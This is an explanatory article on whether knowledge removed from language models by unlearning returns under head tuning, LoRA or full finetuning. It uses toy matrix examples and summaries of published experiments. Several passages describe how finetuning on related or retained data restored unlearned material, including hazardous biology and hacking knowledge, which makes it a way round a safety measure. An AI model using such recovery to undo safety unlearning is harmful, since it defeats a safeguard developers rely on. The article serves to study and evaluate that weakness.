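# How unlearned knowledge returns under head tuning, low-rank adaptation and full finetuning

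## What is unlearning, and what can each finetuning method change?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping its other abilities intact. Developers train large language models on huge collections of text that contain copyrighted books, personal data and harmful material, which someone may later want removed. Privacy regulation and copyright lawsuits add pressure to do so. The surest method is to delete the offending documents and retrain from scratch, but for a large model that costs about as much as the first training run. Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge at lower cost by editing the model's existing weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

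Unlearning aims to remove the influence of one dataset, the *forget set*, while preserving the model's performance on another, the *retain set*. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, state the usual standard of success: the edited model should behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. This standard is demanding because a model that never saw a text has nothing about it to recover. Many tests check only whether the edited model still answers questions about the forget set.

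Finetuning can expose a model that passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one. Finetuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset for a particular purpose. This often brings back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, which is called *recovery*. Recovery differs from learning the facts anew from the finetuning data, as a model that never had them would. It is easiest to recognise when the finetuning data do not contain the lost facts. Yoon and colleagues describe two such cases from earlier work. In one, researchers made a model unlearn a passage of a Harry Potter novel, then finetuned it on general descriptions of the characters, and it reproduced the passage. In the other, finetuning on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of the business questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models.

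Finetuning methods differ in which weights they can change. *Head tuning* trains only a new output layer on top of a frozen model. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to some of them. *Full finetuning* trains all the weights. Head tuning may be enough to recover a fact that unlearning has only hidden, but it may not recover one that unlearning has destroyed in the middle of the network, because it changes only the last layer.

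### How unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods finetune the model on the forget set to remove knowledge. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, while *gradient ascent* raises it on the forget set. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent can continue after the model has forgotten the material and wreck its general ability, so practitioners often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response and lowers its probability relative to the original model. This push weakens once the probability is far below its starting value, so NPO is gentler than gradient ascent.

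*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) at one chosen layer. It trains them toward a fixed random direction when the input resembles the forget set, and keeps them near their original values on the retain set. The later layers then receive little usable information about forbidden topics.

The remaining family is *ablation*, which removes part of the network outright. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, did this to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They kept the original weights $\theta$ fixed and learned a mask $m$ with a 0 or a 1 for each weight. A 1 marks a weight for removal, so the model that remains is

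$$f\big(x,\ (1-m)\odot\theta\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and every marked weight becomes zero. The learning procedure pulls the mask in several directions at once. On the target facts, which are short statements such as "A house is a building", the remaining model should spread its guesses evenly over the whole vocabulary. On other facts and on ordinary text, its predictions should match the original's. And the mask should stay small. Bayazit and colleagues call the removed weights a *knowledge-critical subnetwork*.

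The search covered only the large weight matrices in the upper half of the network. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, those matrices hold about 42.5 million weights. For facts drawn from the dictionary database WordNet, the masks removed 1.4 per cent of these weights on average, or roughly 600,000. These were *weight masks*, which select weights individually. Bayazit and colleagues also tried a *neuron mask*, which removes all the weights in a layer that connect to the same input neuron as a group. It suppressed the target facts more strongly but did more damage to unrelated ones.

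Ablation is convenient for studying recovery because the experimenter knows exactly where the edit is. Gradient ascent and NPO make small changes to a great many weights, and nobody can identify where the fact used to be. However, ablation is also the family of methods least like everyday unlearning practice, so a result about zeroed weights may not carry over to a model unlearned by NPO.

### What each finetuning method may change

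Head tuning treats the model as a fixed function that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its *features*. A new layer reads those features. For a multiple-choice question the procedure pairs the question with each answer option, runs each pair through the model, takes the features at the end of the text and computes a score

$$s = w\cdot h(x) + b.$$

The option with the highest score is the model's answer. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so head tuning cannot recover a fact if the features don't encode it, or encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

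LoRA reaches inside. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap way to adapt very large models, and *BaLoRA*, a paper from May 2026 that builds on the method, still gives essentially the same definition. Take a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA, \qquad B \text{ is } d\times r,\quad A \text{ is } r\times k.$$

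The *rank* $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can act in, and is usually much smaller than $d$ and $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction, and dividing by $r$ reduces the retuning needed when the rank changes. Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and an unlearned model starts finetuning exactly as unlearning left it. After training, the user can add the correction to $W$ and store a single matrix.

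Full finetuning can change every entry of every matrix in the model. It takes the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ has as many free entries as the model has parameters.

These methods are nested, at least in principle. If LoRA trains the same new head alongside its correction, it can produce any model that head tuning can, and full finetuning can produce any model that LoRA can. Hu and colleagues add that LoRA on all the weight matrices roughly regains the range of full finetuning once $r$ reaches the rank of those matrices. Which of the possible models training reaches depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, so a method that can produce more models won't necessarily recover more of the lost knowledge.

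The parameter counts for GPT-2 small show how much the finetuning methods differ. The model's dimensions are listed in the *GPT-2* documentation from Hugging Face, a platform where many researchers get models and the code to run them. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, feature vectors of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) and room for 1,024 token positions in a text.

After the ablation, Bayazit and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 small on multiple-choice questions with five answer options. For head tuning they trained a head with one output, which scores each option in turn using the same 768 weights, rather than a separate set for each option. They used a ready-made "Double Heads" version of GPT-2, and Hugging Face's code for it fixes the number of outputs at one. A bias brings the total to 769 parameters, but it adds the same amount to all five scores and so never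 changes which one is highest. GPT-2 also has a head that predicts the next token, with 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 weights, which stays frozen here. Training that head could also be called head tuning, but it would be a much bigger intervention, especially because the model uses the same weights to read its input.

For LoRA the count depends on which matrices receive a correction. A matrix with $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs costs $r(k+d)$ trainable numbers. GPT-2 computes three quantities for its attention mechanism (queries, keys and values) with one joint matrix per layer, which takes 768 numbers in and gives 2,304 out. At rank 16, the rank Bayazit and colleagues used, twelve such corrections come to

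$$12\times 16\times(768+2{,}304) = 589{,}824.$$

The formula matches a small public example, *distilgpt2-lora-fact*. The user yennj12 applied LoRA at rank 8 to the joint matrices of a six-layer relative of GPT-2 and reported 147,456 trainable parameters, which is 6 × 8 × 3,072.

Bayazit and colleagues mention trainable matrices in each layer but don't list which weights they adapt, so 0.59 million is an assumption about their setup. According to Hugging Face's guide, users of its LoRA software can choose which weights to adapt, and can also train a new classification head in full alongside the correction. Hu and colleagues, who worked with other models, mostly corrected the query and value matrices as two separate square blocks, each as wide as the model's features. In GPT-2 small those blocks would be 768 by 768, and correcting both in every layer at rank 16 would take the same number of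 trainable parameters, 589,824. Correcting all four large matrices in every layer would take four times as many, 2,359,296.

Full finetuning includes everything. Each layer holds 7,087,872 parameters, biases and normalisation included, and the rest of the sum is the two embedding tables and a final normalisation step:

$$12\times 7{,}087{,}872 + 38{,}597{,}376 + 786{,}432 + 1{,}536 = 124{,}439{,}808.$$

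People usually give this model's size as 117 million parameters, as do Bayazit and colleagues, but the shapes in the code add up to 124 million. The difference does not affect anything below.

| Method | What training may change | Trainable parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | One scoring layer | 769 | 0.0006% |
| LoRA, rank 16, joint attention matrix | A rank-16 correction in each layer | 589,824 | 0.47% |
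| Full finetuning | Every weight | 124,439,808 | 100% |

The LoRA and full finetuning rows leave out the new scoring head, which would add 769 to each. LoRA has about 770 times as many free numbers as the head, and full finetuning about 210 times as many as LoRA. It is tempting to stop there and predict that recovery rises with the count. But the methods differ in *where* they act as well as in how much they can change, and a comparison of just these three cannot separate the two. (How much a given number of parameters can store is a further matter again.)

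### A toy model with three facts

A network with one weight matrix is enough to show the difference. Let there be three questions, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, where $e_i$ is a list of three numbers with a 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Let the correct answer to each question be the same list. The identity matrix then stores all three facts, and an ablation that zeroes the last diagonal entry removes one of them:

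$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}
\quad\longrightarrow\quad
\tilde W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Questions one and two still get their answers. Question three now gives $\tilde W e_3 = (0,0,0)$.

Put a trainable readout $R$ on top and leave $\tilde W$ frozen. Whatever numbers $R$ contains, $R\,\tilde W e_3 = R\cdot 0 = 0$. The features for the lost question are zero, and no weighted sum of zeros is anything else. There is one loophole. A readout with a bias for each answer can give some fixed default whenever its features are zero, and training can set that default to answer three. But the loophole has room for one fact only. Zero a second diagonal entry and questions two and three both arrive at the readout as $(0,0,0)$. Every readout, however elaborate, must then treat them alike. Even in the one-fact case the default came out of the finetuning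 data, so the readout has learned the answer anew and recovered nothing. (The GPT-2 scoring head lacks even this loophole, because its single bias cancels.)

Full finetuning does better because a weight set to zero can still learn. If the loss is half the squared distance between the output and the correct answer, the gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is the error in output $i$ times the value of input $j$. When training presents question three, the error in output three is −1 and the input is 1, so the gradient on the zeroed weight is −1. With a step size of one half, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on toward 1, while every other entry stays the same. Bayazit and colleagues note that this was also true in their experiment, where they set the removed weights to zero by hand and full finetuning was free to change them again. Keeping those weights at zero requires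 reapplying the mask during training. The exception is a neuron that has lost its bias and all its incoming and outgoing connections. No signal enters it and no error flows back to it, so the gradient is zero.

LoRA repairs the toy too, with a rank of one. Take $\alpha = r = 1$, let $B$ be the column $(0,0,1)$ and let $A$ be the row $(0,0,1)$. Their product has a single 1 in the bottom right corner, and

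$$\tilde W + BA = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} = W.$$

Freezing $\tilde W$ did not preserve the ablation. The frozen matrix still contains the zero, but merging adds the correction to it, which restores the original model exactly. The same can happen in GPT-2 wherever LoRA corrects a matrix from which the mask has removed weights.

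Getting there by training is slightly harder because $A$ starts with random numbers $(a_1,a_2,a_3)$. If the finetuning data contain only question three, $a_1$ and $a_2$ never change. The correction fills the whole bottom row with some multiple of $(a_1,a_2,a_3)$, so the model also adds a bit of answer three to its answers to questions one and two. Including those questions in the data gradually removes this side effect. Full finetuning avoids it here because it can adjust the one entry alone.

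If we now zero two entries, only the first fact survives. Restoring the other two facts takes an update with two 1s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank 2, so no product of one column and one row can equal it. The best rank-1 update either restores one fact and leaves the other at zero, or restores both halfway and mixes them up. A rank-2 update restores both facts exactly, as does full finetuning when both questions are in the data.

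Most experiments require less than exact repair, however. On a multiple-choice test, the right answer only has to score highest. Let $B$ be the column $(0,1,-1)$ and $A$ the row $(0,1,-1)$. Question two now gives $(0,1,-1)$ and question three gives $(0,-1,1)$, while question one is unchanged, so rank 1 is enough to put the right answer on top for all three. Rank 2 is enough for any number of facts, if the numbers are precise enough, because each fact can have its own direction on a circle, so that each question matches its own answer best. A low rank by itself is therefore a weaker obstacle to recovery on a benchmark than the algebra of exact repair suggests. Low rank can also be enough in ordinary adaptation. When Hu and colleagues corrected the query and value matrices of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, rank 1 scored 73.4 per cent on a task of turning questions into database queries and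 rank 64 scored 73.5. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave adapting a model to a language it had not been trained on as a possible exception.

So far the finetuning data have always included the lost question, so the model may simply have learned the answer again. Suppose instead that the data contain only questions one and two. The third input is then zero in every example, so the gradient on the third column is also zero, and the erased entry stays at zero however long training runs. In this toy model, unrelated data do not restore the lost answer under any of the three methods.

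Real models do recover from data that omit the lost facts, so their facts cannot be stored as separately as this. A small change to the toy shows what is missing. Let two facts depend on a shared weight $g$, so that the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&g&0\\0&0&g\end{pmatrix},$$

with $g=1$ originally, and let the unlearning set $g$ to 0. Both facts vanish. Finetune on question two alone and the gradient raises $g$ back toward 1, which brings back answer three, though nobody trained on it. The data taught nothing about fact three. They reopened a gate on which it happened to depend. Head tuning remains stuck, because the gate lies below the readout.

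Yoon and colleagues found evidence of something similar in a language model. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that knew all 200 authors unlearn ten, then tested whether finetuning would make it give those ten authors' full names again. One finetuning set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but for authors the model was supposed to remember. The same-wording set restored more of the lost names under every unlearning method they tried. After unlearning by 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-wording set restored names within a few updates, while the same-author set restored none even after many.

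The lost names must still have been somewhere in the weights, because copying from the finetuning data cannot explain this pattern. The same-author questions contain the names in plain text ("In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"), whereas the same-wording questions do not. Yoon and colleagues also found that the same-wording questions were closer to the lost questions in the model's internal representations, and that training on them moved the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the lost questions would have. This is how the shared weight $g$ behaves, but across a network with billions of weights.

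## Does finetuning bring back old knowledge or teach it again?

Yoon and colleagues' experiment rules out copying from the finetuning data more clearly than most. Suppose unlearning leaves a model unable to say whether Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978, and after finetuning it picks 1975. If the finetuning data gave the date, the model may have learned it again. If the data mentioned that Franco died in November 1975, the model may have inferred the answer. If the data consisted of other multiple-choice questions, the model may have got better at multiple choice. Accuracy would rise in all of these cases, as it would if the date had been in the weights all along.

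To tell whether finetuning brings back old knowledge or teaches it again, we need to compare the unlearned model with a *retrained control*, a model trained without the forget set. Researchers finetune both in exactly the same way. Because the control never had the knowledge, its gain measures how much the finetuning data alone can teach.

### Subtracting the control's gain

Take some invented scores on a four-option test of the forget set, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

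| Finetuning data | Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the tested facts | Unlearned | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Include the tested facts | Retrained control | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Leave them out | Unlearned | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| Leave them out | Retrained control | 30 | 33 | 3 |

The estimate of recovery is the unlearned model's gain minus the control's. This is 50 − 25 = 25 points when the finetuning data include the tested facts, and 45 − 3 = 42 points when the data leave them out. The second experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of recovery, even though its raw gain is smaller.

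Subtracting the control's result from the unlearned model's can mislead in two ways. If the finetuning data contain the answers and training runs long enough, both models reach 100 per cent and the difference is zero, even if the unlearned model had retained every fact. The models may also start from different scores. An unlearned model that rises from 60 to 80 per cent, having started high because unlearning was incomplete, gains less than a control that rises from 30 to 55, but finishes 25 points ahead. The comparison should therefore include final scores as well as gains.

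Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model as a control, so most instead choose finetuning data from which such a control should learn almost nothing.

### Finetuning on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the facts to be forgotten into groups. They unlearned all of them, finetuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Their facts include the answer to the Juan Carlos question and the year Pac-Man came out. Knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help to date the coronation.

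Their main model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Three of the four datasets covered facts it had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, the MMLU exam regrouped into unrelated subjects, and a set of questions about hazardous biology and hacking, with near-duplicates removed. The fourth gave birth years for invented people, which they first had to teach the model. Each group held 157 questions, so finetuning used 628. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for finetuning and testing. This was presumably full finetuning, since they describe no adapter or frozen layers.

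Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, finetuning on the other groups brought every unlearned model back to at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy. The original model received the same finetuning before the comparison, so practice with the format can't explain how close the unlearned models came to it. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Finetuning still recovered the years when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25 per cent.

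The 88 per cent slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 per cent, for example, the unlearned model would score about 70 after finetuning. Counting only points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, it would still have regained 83 per cent of what the original knew.

The results for the invented birthdays were different. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but after the other two methods the ratio was below 35 per cent. Here Deeb and Roger had a real control, a Llama that had never seen the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same finetuning. If the original model scored between 90 and 100 per cent, a ratio of 35 per cent means an accuracy of 31.5 to 35 per cent, hardly better than the control, so this test found almost nothing left to recover after those two methods.

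That could mean that facts from a short finetuning run are stored shallowly and are easy to erase, as Deeb and Roger suspect, in which case benchmarks that train a model on invented facts and then remove them make unlearning look better than it is. The methods may also have hidden each birthday separately, so that uncovering some did not uncover the rest. To probe the second possibility, Deeb and Roger built a model in which unlearning could only hide knowledge. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays using only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, while accuracy on the others was still 82 per cent. Finetuning on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83 per cent. The test can therefore uncover knowledge that has been hidden quite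 selectively, although this case was artificial.

In an early version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and finetuning did recover the forgotten information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them and the result reversed. A test with disjoint facts depends on the facts being truly independent, and even a few duplicates can break that independence.

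Shengyuan Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, ran a similar test with LoRA. They taught TOFU's invented authors to Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, and used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of them. They then finetuned it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for their other books. After unlearning, the model had replaced the title *Le Petit Sultan* with "Tensor Law", but after 30 steps of finetuning it gave the right title again.

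Across the ten authors, the success rate was 40 per cent after 30 steps, 30 per cent after 48 and 20 per cent after 60. A plain Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU, finetuned on the same questions, scored zero each time. This control is weaker than a retrained one, because it also had not been trained on the other 190 authors, but that hardly matters for titles nobody could guess. The decline with more training is a bigger problem, because stopping the finetuning at the wrong step will underestimate how much knowledge remained. By step 48 the model answered "Promise by the River Algiers", a garbled version of *Promise by the Seine*, the book in its finetuning data.

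### Finetuning on texts that are only related

An attacker may not have any of the forget set, so Hu and colleagues, who ran the Harry Potter experiment described earlier, also tried public information. In another experiment, they used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of biological and cyber attacks from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, then finetuned all its weights on general paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about the same topics. They told GPT-4 to leave out the answers to the test questions, then had it filter its own text. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the model's answers 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after finetuning.

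This makes copying unlikely but leaves other explanations open. The unlearned model produced broken text, so some of the improvement must come from recovering the ability to write coherent sentences. Finetuning on general paragraphs also helps a model reason toward an answer. A control model never trained on the material would have shown how much of the rise these effects explain, but no such control existed for Zephyr.

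To see why some texts bring back unlearned knowledge better than others, Hu and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then finetuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the pair came back in every test if the original lists had repeated it seven times, in 23 per cent of tests if they had repeated it three times, and never if it had appeared only once. Finetuning on other texts was less effective, bringing the pair back in 20 per cent of tests with women's names and 9 per cent with gibberish.

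The effect of repetition is hard to explain as new learning, because "Mark" appeared in none of the finetuning lists. The 9 per cent result for gibberish is weaker evidence, because Mark is a common name and a model continuing a list of men's names will sometimes write it after Anthony by chance.

These experiments are from 2024 and used models that are now old. Later work has revised the explanation more than the effect. Hu and colleagues stressed how closely the finetuning text relates to the lost facts, whereas Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiment pointed to shared wording. They also found that breaking up repeated sentence patterns in the forget set made unlearning more resistant to recovery. Their experiments include a retrained control too.

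### Finetuning on the retain set alone

In *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this question in image classifiers because they are small enough to retrain. Their main model was ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model had to unlearn the correct label for 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures in the training data, which made up the forget set.

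A model will label an ordinary photograph of an airplane correctly even if that photograph was not in its training data, so unlearning it leaves nothing to recover. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose the airplane pictures that models most often get wrong unless they have trained on them. A ResNet retrained without these pictures labelled slightly under half of them correctly.

Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. SCRUB pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while holding the others in place, Circuit Breakers does the same to internal representations, and a third method trains on random labels. Siddiqui and colleagues then finetuned the models for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 100. The retrained control's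 accuracy did not change under the same finetuning.

This is the clearest evidence for recovery in this group of experiments. The finetuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, and the control shows that a model does not learn to label them from the remaining pictures. The control's 300 earlier epochs on the retain set could explain why its results stayed flat, but they also support this conclusion, because the control had learned those pictures thoroughly and still could not label the forgotten ones.

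Siddiqui and colleagues also found that somewhat less knowledge came back when they replaced the retain set, which came from the original training data, with unseen test pictures of the same kind. A common privacy test, used to identify whether a picture was in the training data, had not indicated that the knowledge could return. On the SCRUB model it was right 51.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

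The control matters more once the finetuning data include some of the forget set. Adding 100 of the forgotten airplanes improved the control slightly on the rest. When the forget set came from all ten classes, the control did not improve, because training on odd pictures of frogs does little to help a model recognize odd pictures of trucks.

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the paper reports that retain-only finetuning raised SCRUB's score on the forget set from 85.7 to 93.4 per cent, a gain of 7.7 points. The control fell from 67.5 to 63.5, a loss of 4.0. Subtracting the control's change from SCRUB's gives an estimated recovery of 7.7 − (−4.0) = 11.7 points. SCRUB finished 29.9 points above the control, but 18.2 of those points were there before finetuning because its unlearning was incomplete. The scores before finetuning are all whole multiples of 1/77, which suggests that each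 picture is worth 1.3 points and that the control's loss is about three pictures.

The experiment can't show whether language models behave the same way. The label of one odd photograph is much simpler than a fact that a language model can state in many wordings, infer from other facts and use in an argument.

### Comparing speed

Another approach is to finetune on the lost material and measure how quickly it returns. If traces remain, the unlearned model should relearn the material faster than a model that never learned it. Deeb and Roger object that such studies usually lack this comparison. Relearning a fact in 50 steps is fast only if a model that never learned it would need more. Some developers also design unlearning methods to slow finetuning, which would make hidden knowledge look deleted. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to the internal representations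 of harmful text. After searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered about as much accuracy as they would get from finetuning the original model.

A retrained control provides the missing baseline if it is finetuned on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of steps, as the unlearned models. Siddiqui and colleagues measured forget-set accuracy every ten steps for both the control and the unlearned models. With the most resistant unlearning methods, accuracy barely changed during finetuning, so these methods did more than delay the return of the knowledge.

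Faster relearning shows that something survived unlearning, but it may be related information rather than the fact itself. A model that has lost a novelist's birthplace but retains her nationality and her books has less to learn than one trained without any text about her, so it will probably learn the birthplace faster.

### Distance in weight space

Siddiqui and colleagues explain the airplane result by how far unlearning moves the weights. Call the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. The distance between them is

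$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

Unlearning with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or random labels moved the weights very little, and finetuning brought back almost all of the unlearned knowledge. Methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set moved the weights further, and less of the knowledge returned.

They also mixed the original model's weights with those of each of the other two models in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of each mixture. Accuracy on the retain set stayed high for every mixture of the original and the SCRUB model. It collapsed midway between the original and the retrained control, although those two models had started from the same random weights. This is usually interpreted to mean that the control is in a different valley of the loss, while the SCRUB model is still in the original's valley,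 partway up the side.

A toy model with a single weight $g$ shows why this might matter. Its answer is $g^2$ to a retained question and $g$ to a forgotten one. Both answers should be 1, as they are in the original model, where $g=1$. If unlearning lowers $g$ to 0.3, both answers become wrong, and finetuning on the retained question restores both by pushing $g$ back to 1. If unlearning lowers $g$ to −0.3 instead, the retained answer is the same as at 0.3, but finetuning moves $g$ to −1. This corrects the retained answer, since $(-1)^2=1$, but the forgotten one stays wrong. The collapse in the middle occurs because $g=0$ halfway between 1 and −1, so the retained answer is lost there.

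Siddiqui and colleagues tested the idea by deliberately moving the weights. In one method, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trained on the retain set for 100 epochs. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model a distance of about $0.02\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 66$. After that training, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 45.8 per cent, and retain-only finetuning raised it to 58.6. That is far below the near-perfect recovery after SCRUB, but the control showed no such gain. The noise also lowered general accuracy. The finetuned model scored 89.6 per cent on the test pictures, about four points less than a model that had barely unlearned anything.

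The evidence goes beyond a correlation, but noise and long retraining change more in a network than its distance from the start. Another method rewarded distance directly, but it failed when Siddiqui and colleagues applied the same settings to a network almost twice the size. They suspect that the settings were wrong for the larger network. A more basic problem is that the direction of the move matters as well as its length. In the toy example, a weight of $g=3$ is further from 1 than −0.3 is, yet finetuning with small steps takes it straight back to 1. Later researchers have argued that distance alone is not enough.

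### Looking at activations

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measure the change in a model's activations instead. For each layer, they use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most. They project the average activation before and after unlearning onto those directions and measure the distance between the two resulting points. They then average this distance over all layers to get one number for the whole model.

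They used it to distinguish failures that look alike in a model's outputs. In one experiment, they made the language model Yi-6B unlearn 100 successive batches of paper abstracts and computer code by gradient ascent, then finetuned it on everything it had unlearned. With a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 9.1 per cent, and finetuning restored it to 80.0. With a rate six times higher, accuracy fell to almost zero, and finetuning raised it only to 2.1. Accuracy was low in both models after unlearning, but the activations had shifted by 11.5 in the first and 133 in the second. A large shift before finetuning predicted that the knowledge would not return.

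Xu and colleagues call the first outcome reversible and the second irreversible. They also call forgetting catastrophic when performance on the retain set collapses too, as happened in both runs. Their term *reversible* differs from *recovered* as this section uses it. They finetuned on the forget set itself, and their main experiments have no retrained control. A model never trained on the texts would also count as reversible if it learned them in one round of finetuning. In some runs, accuracy on the forget set was higher after finetuning than in the original model, reaching 83.8 per cent in the best case. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had sharpened the relevant features. A simpler explanation is that the model had been trained on the same texts once more.

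The retain set provides clearer evidence. In the run with the low learning rate, accuracy on it fell from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent, and finetuning on the forget set alone brought it back to 65.0. The model did not get those answers from the finetuning data, so at least this part looks like recovery, though perhaps only of a general ability to handle such texts.

Xu and colleagues also tried finetuning without the forget set, after using an unlearning method that changes only the most influential weights. Unlearning had lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent, and finetuning on retained texts raised it to 46.9. In a second run with stronger unlearning, finetuning on unrelated texts raised it from 27.8 to 31.5. They describe this forgetting as "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is the right qualifier because finetuning on even a tenth of the forget set restored performance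 in their main experiments. It is also unclear what score complete removal should produce, since abstracts and code are partly predictable and a model that had never seen these ones would still score above zero.

They attribute the reversible cases to small changes near the output, which can ruin a model's answers while the layers below still compute much the same features as before. If so, repairing the part near the output might be enough to bring the answers back.

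## Can a new output layer alone bring knowledge back?

After head tuning, the new output layer may answer questions that the unlearned model got wrong. If it did not learn those answers from its training data, then the features still contained the information, and unlearning had only changed how the model turned those features into an answer. Xu and colleagues suspected something like this in their reversible cases, where the damage seemed to be near the output.

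Failure to recover the knowledge is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this kind of output layer, trained on these data, could not extract the answer. The features may still encode the answer in a form that no weighted sum can pick out, an earlier layer may still contain it, or there may have been too little training data. Bayazit and colleagues removed a knowledge-critical subnetwork from GPT-2 small and then tuned a head on the model, which scored near chance. That result is compatible with real erasure and with each of these other explanations.

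### How an output layer can hide what the features contain

Take a model with three features and two output scores, and compare the features of a forgotten picture in a retrained control ($h_r$) and an unlearned model ($h_u$):

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad h_r=(0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0),\qquad h_u=(0.2,\ 0.2,\ 5).$$

Both models output (0.2, 0.2), so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. But if the 5 appears only for forgotten pictures, a new output layer with some weight on the third feature can pick out those pictures. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove the general version in *Erased, but Not Gone* by adding a vector $z$ for which $Wz=0$ to the features of every forgotten picture. An image classifier can have many such vectors. ResNet-18, for example, computes ten class scores from 512 features, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the output.

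Language models have less room. Llama 2 7B computes 32,000 token scores from 4,096 features, and there may be no direction that leaves all the scores unchanged. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore consider directions that hardly matter. Token probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so moving the features along a unit vector $v$ has no visible effect if it raises every score equally. The departure from this is

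$$\Delta(v)=\min_{\lambda}\max_i\big|(Wv)_i-\lambda\big|.$$

Under some assumptions about noise, they prove that if $\Delta(v)\le\varepsilon$, the next token reveals at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$ about a secret $S$, where $\mu_S$ is the average position of the features along $v$ for each value of the secret. Their lower bound on the information in the features does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The features can therefore contain a lot of information about $S$ even when the next token reveals almost none. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether it happens with actual unlearning methods.

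### Unlearning confined to the last layer

*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) introduces *head distillation*, a method that cannot remove anything from the features because it trains only the final linear layer and freezes the rest of the network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, that layer learns to copy the original model's outputs, with the score of the forgotten class set to minus infinity.

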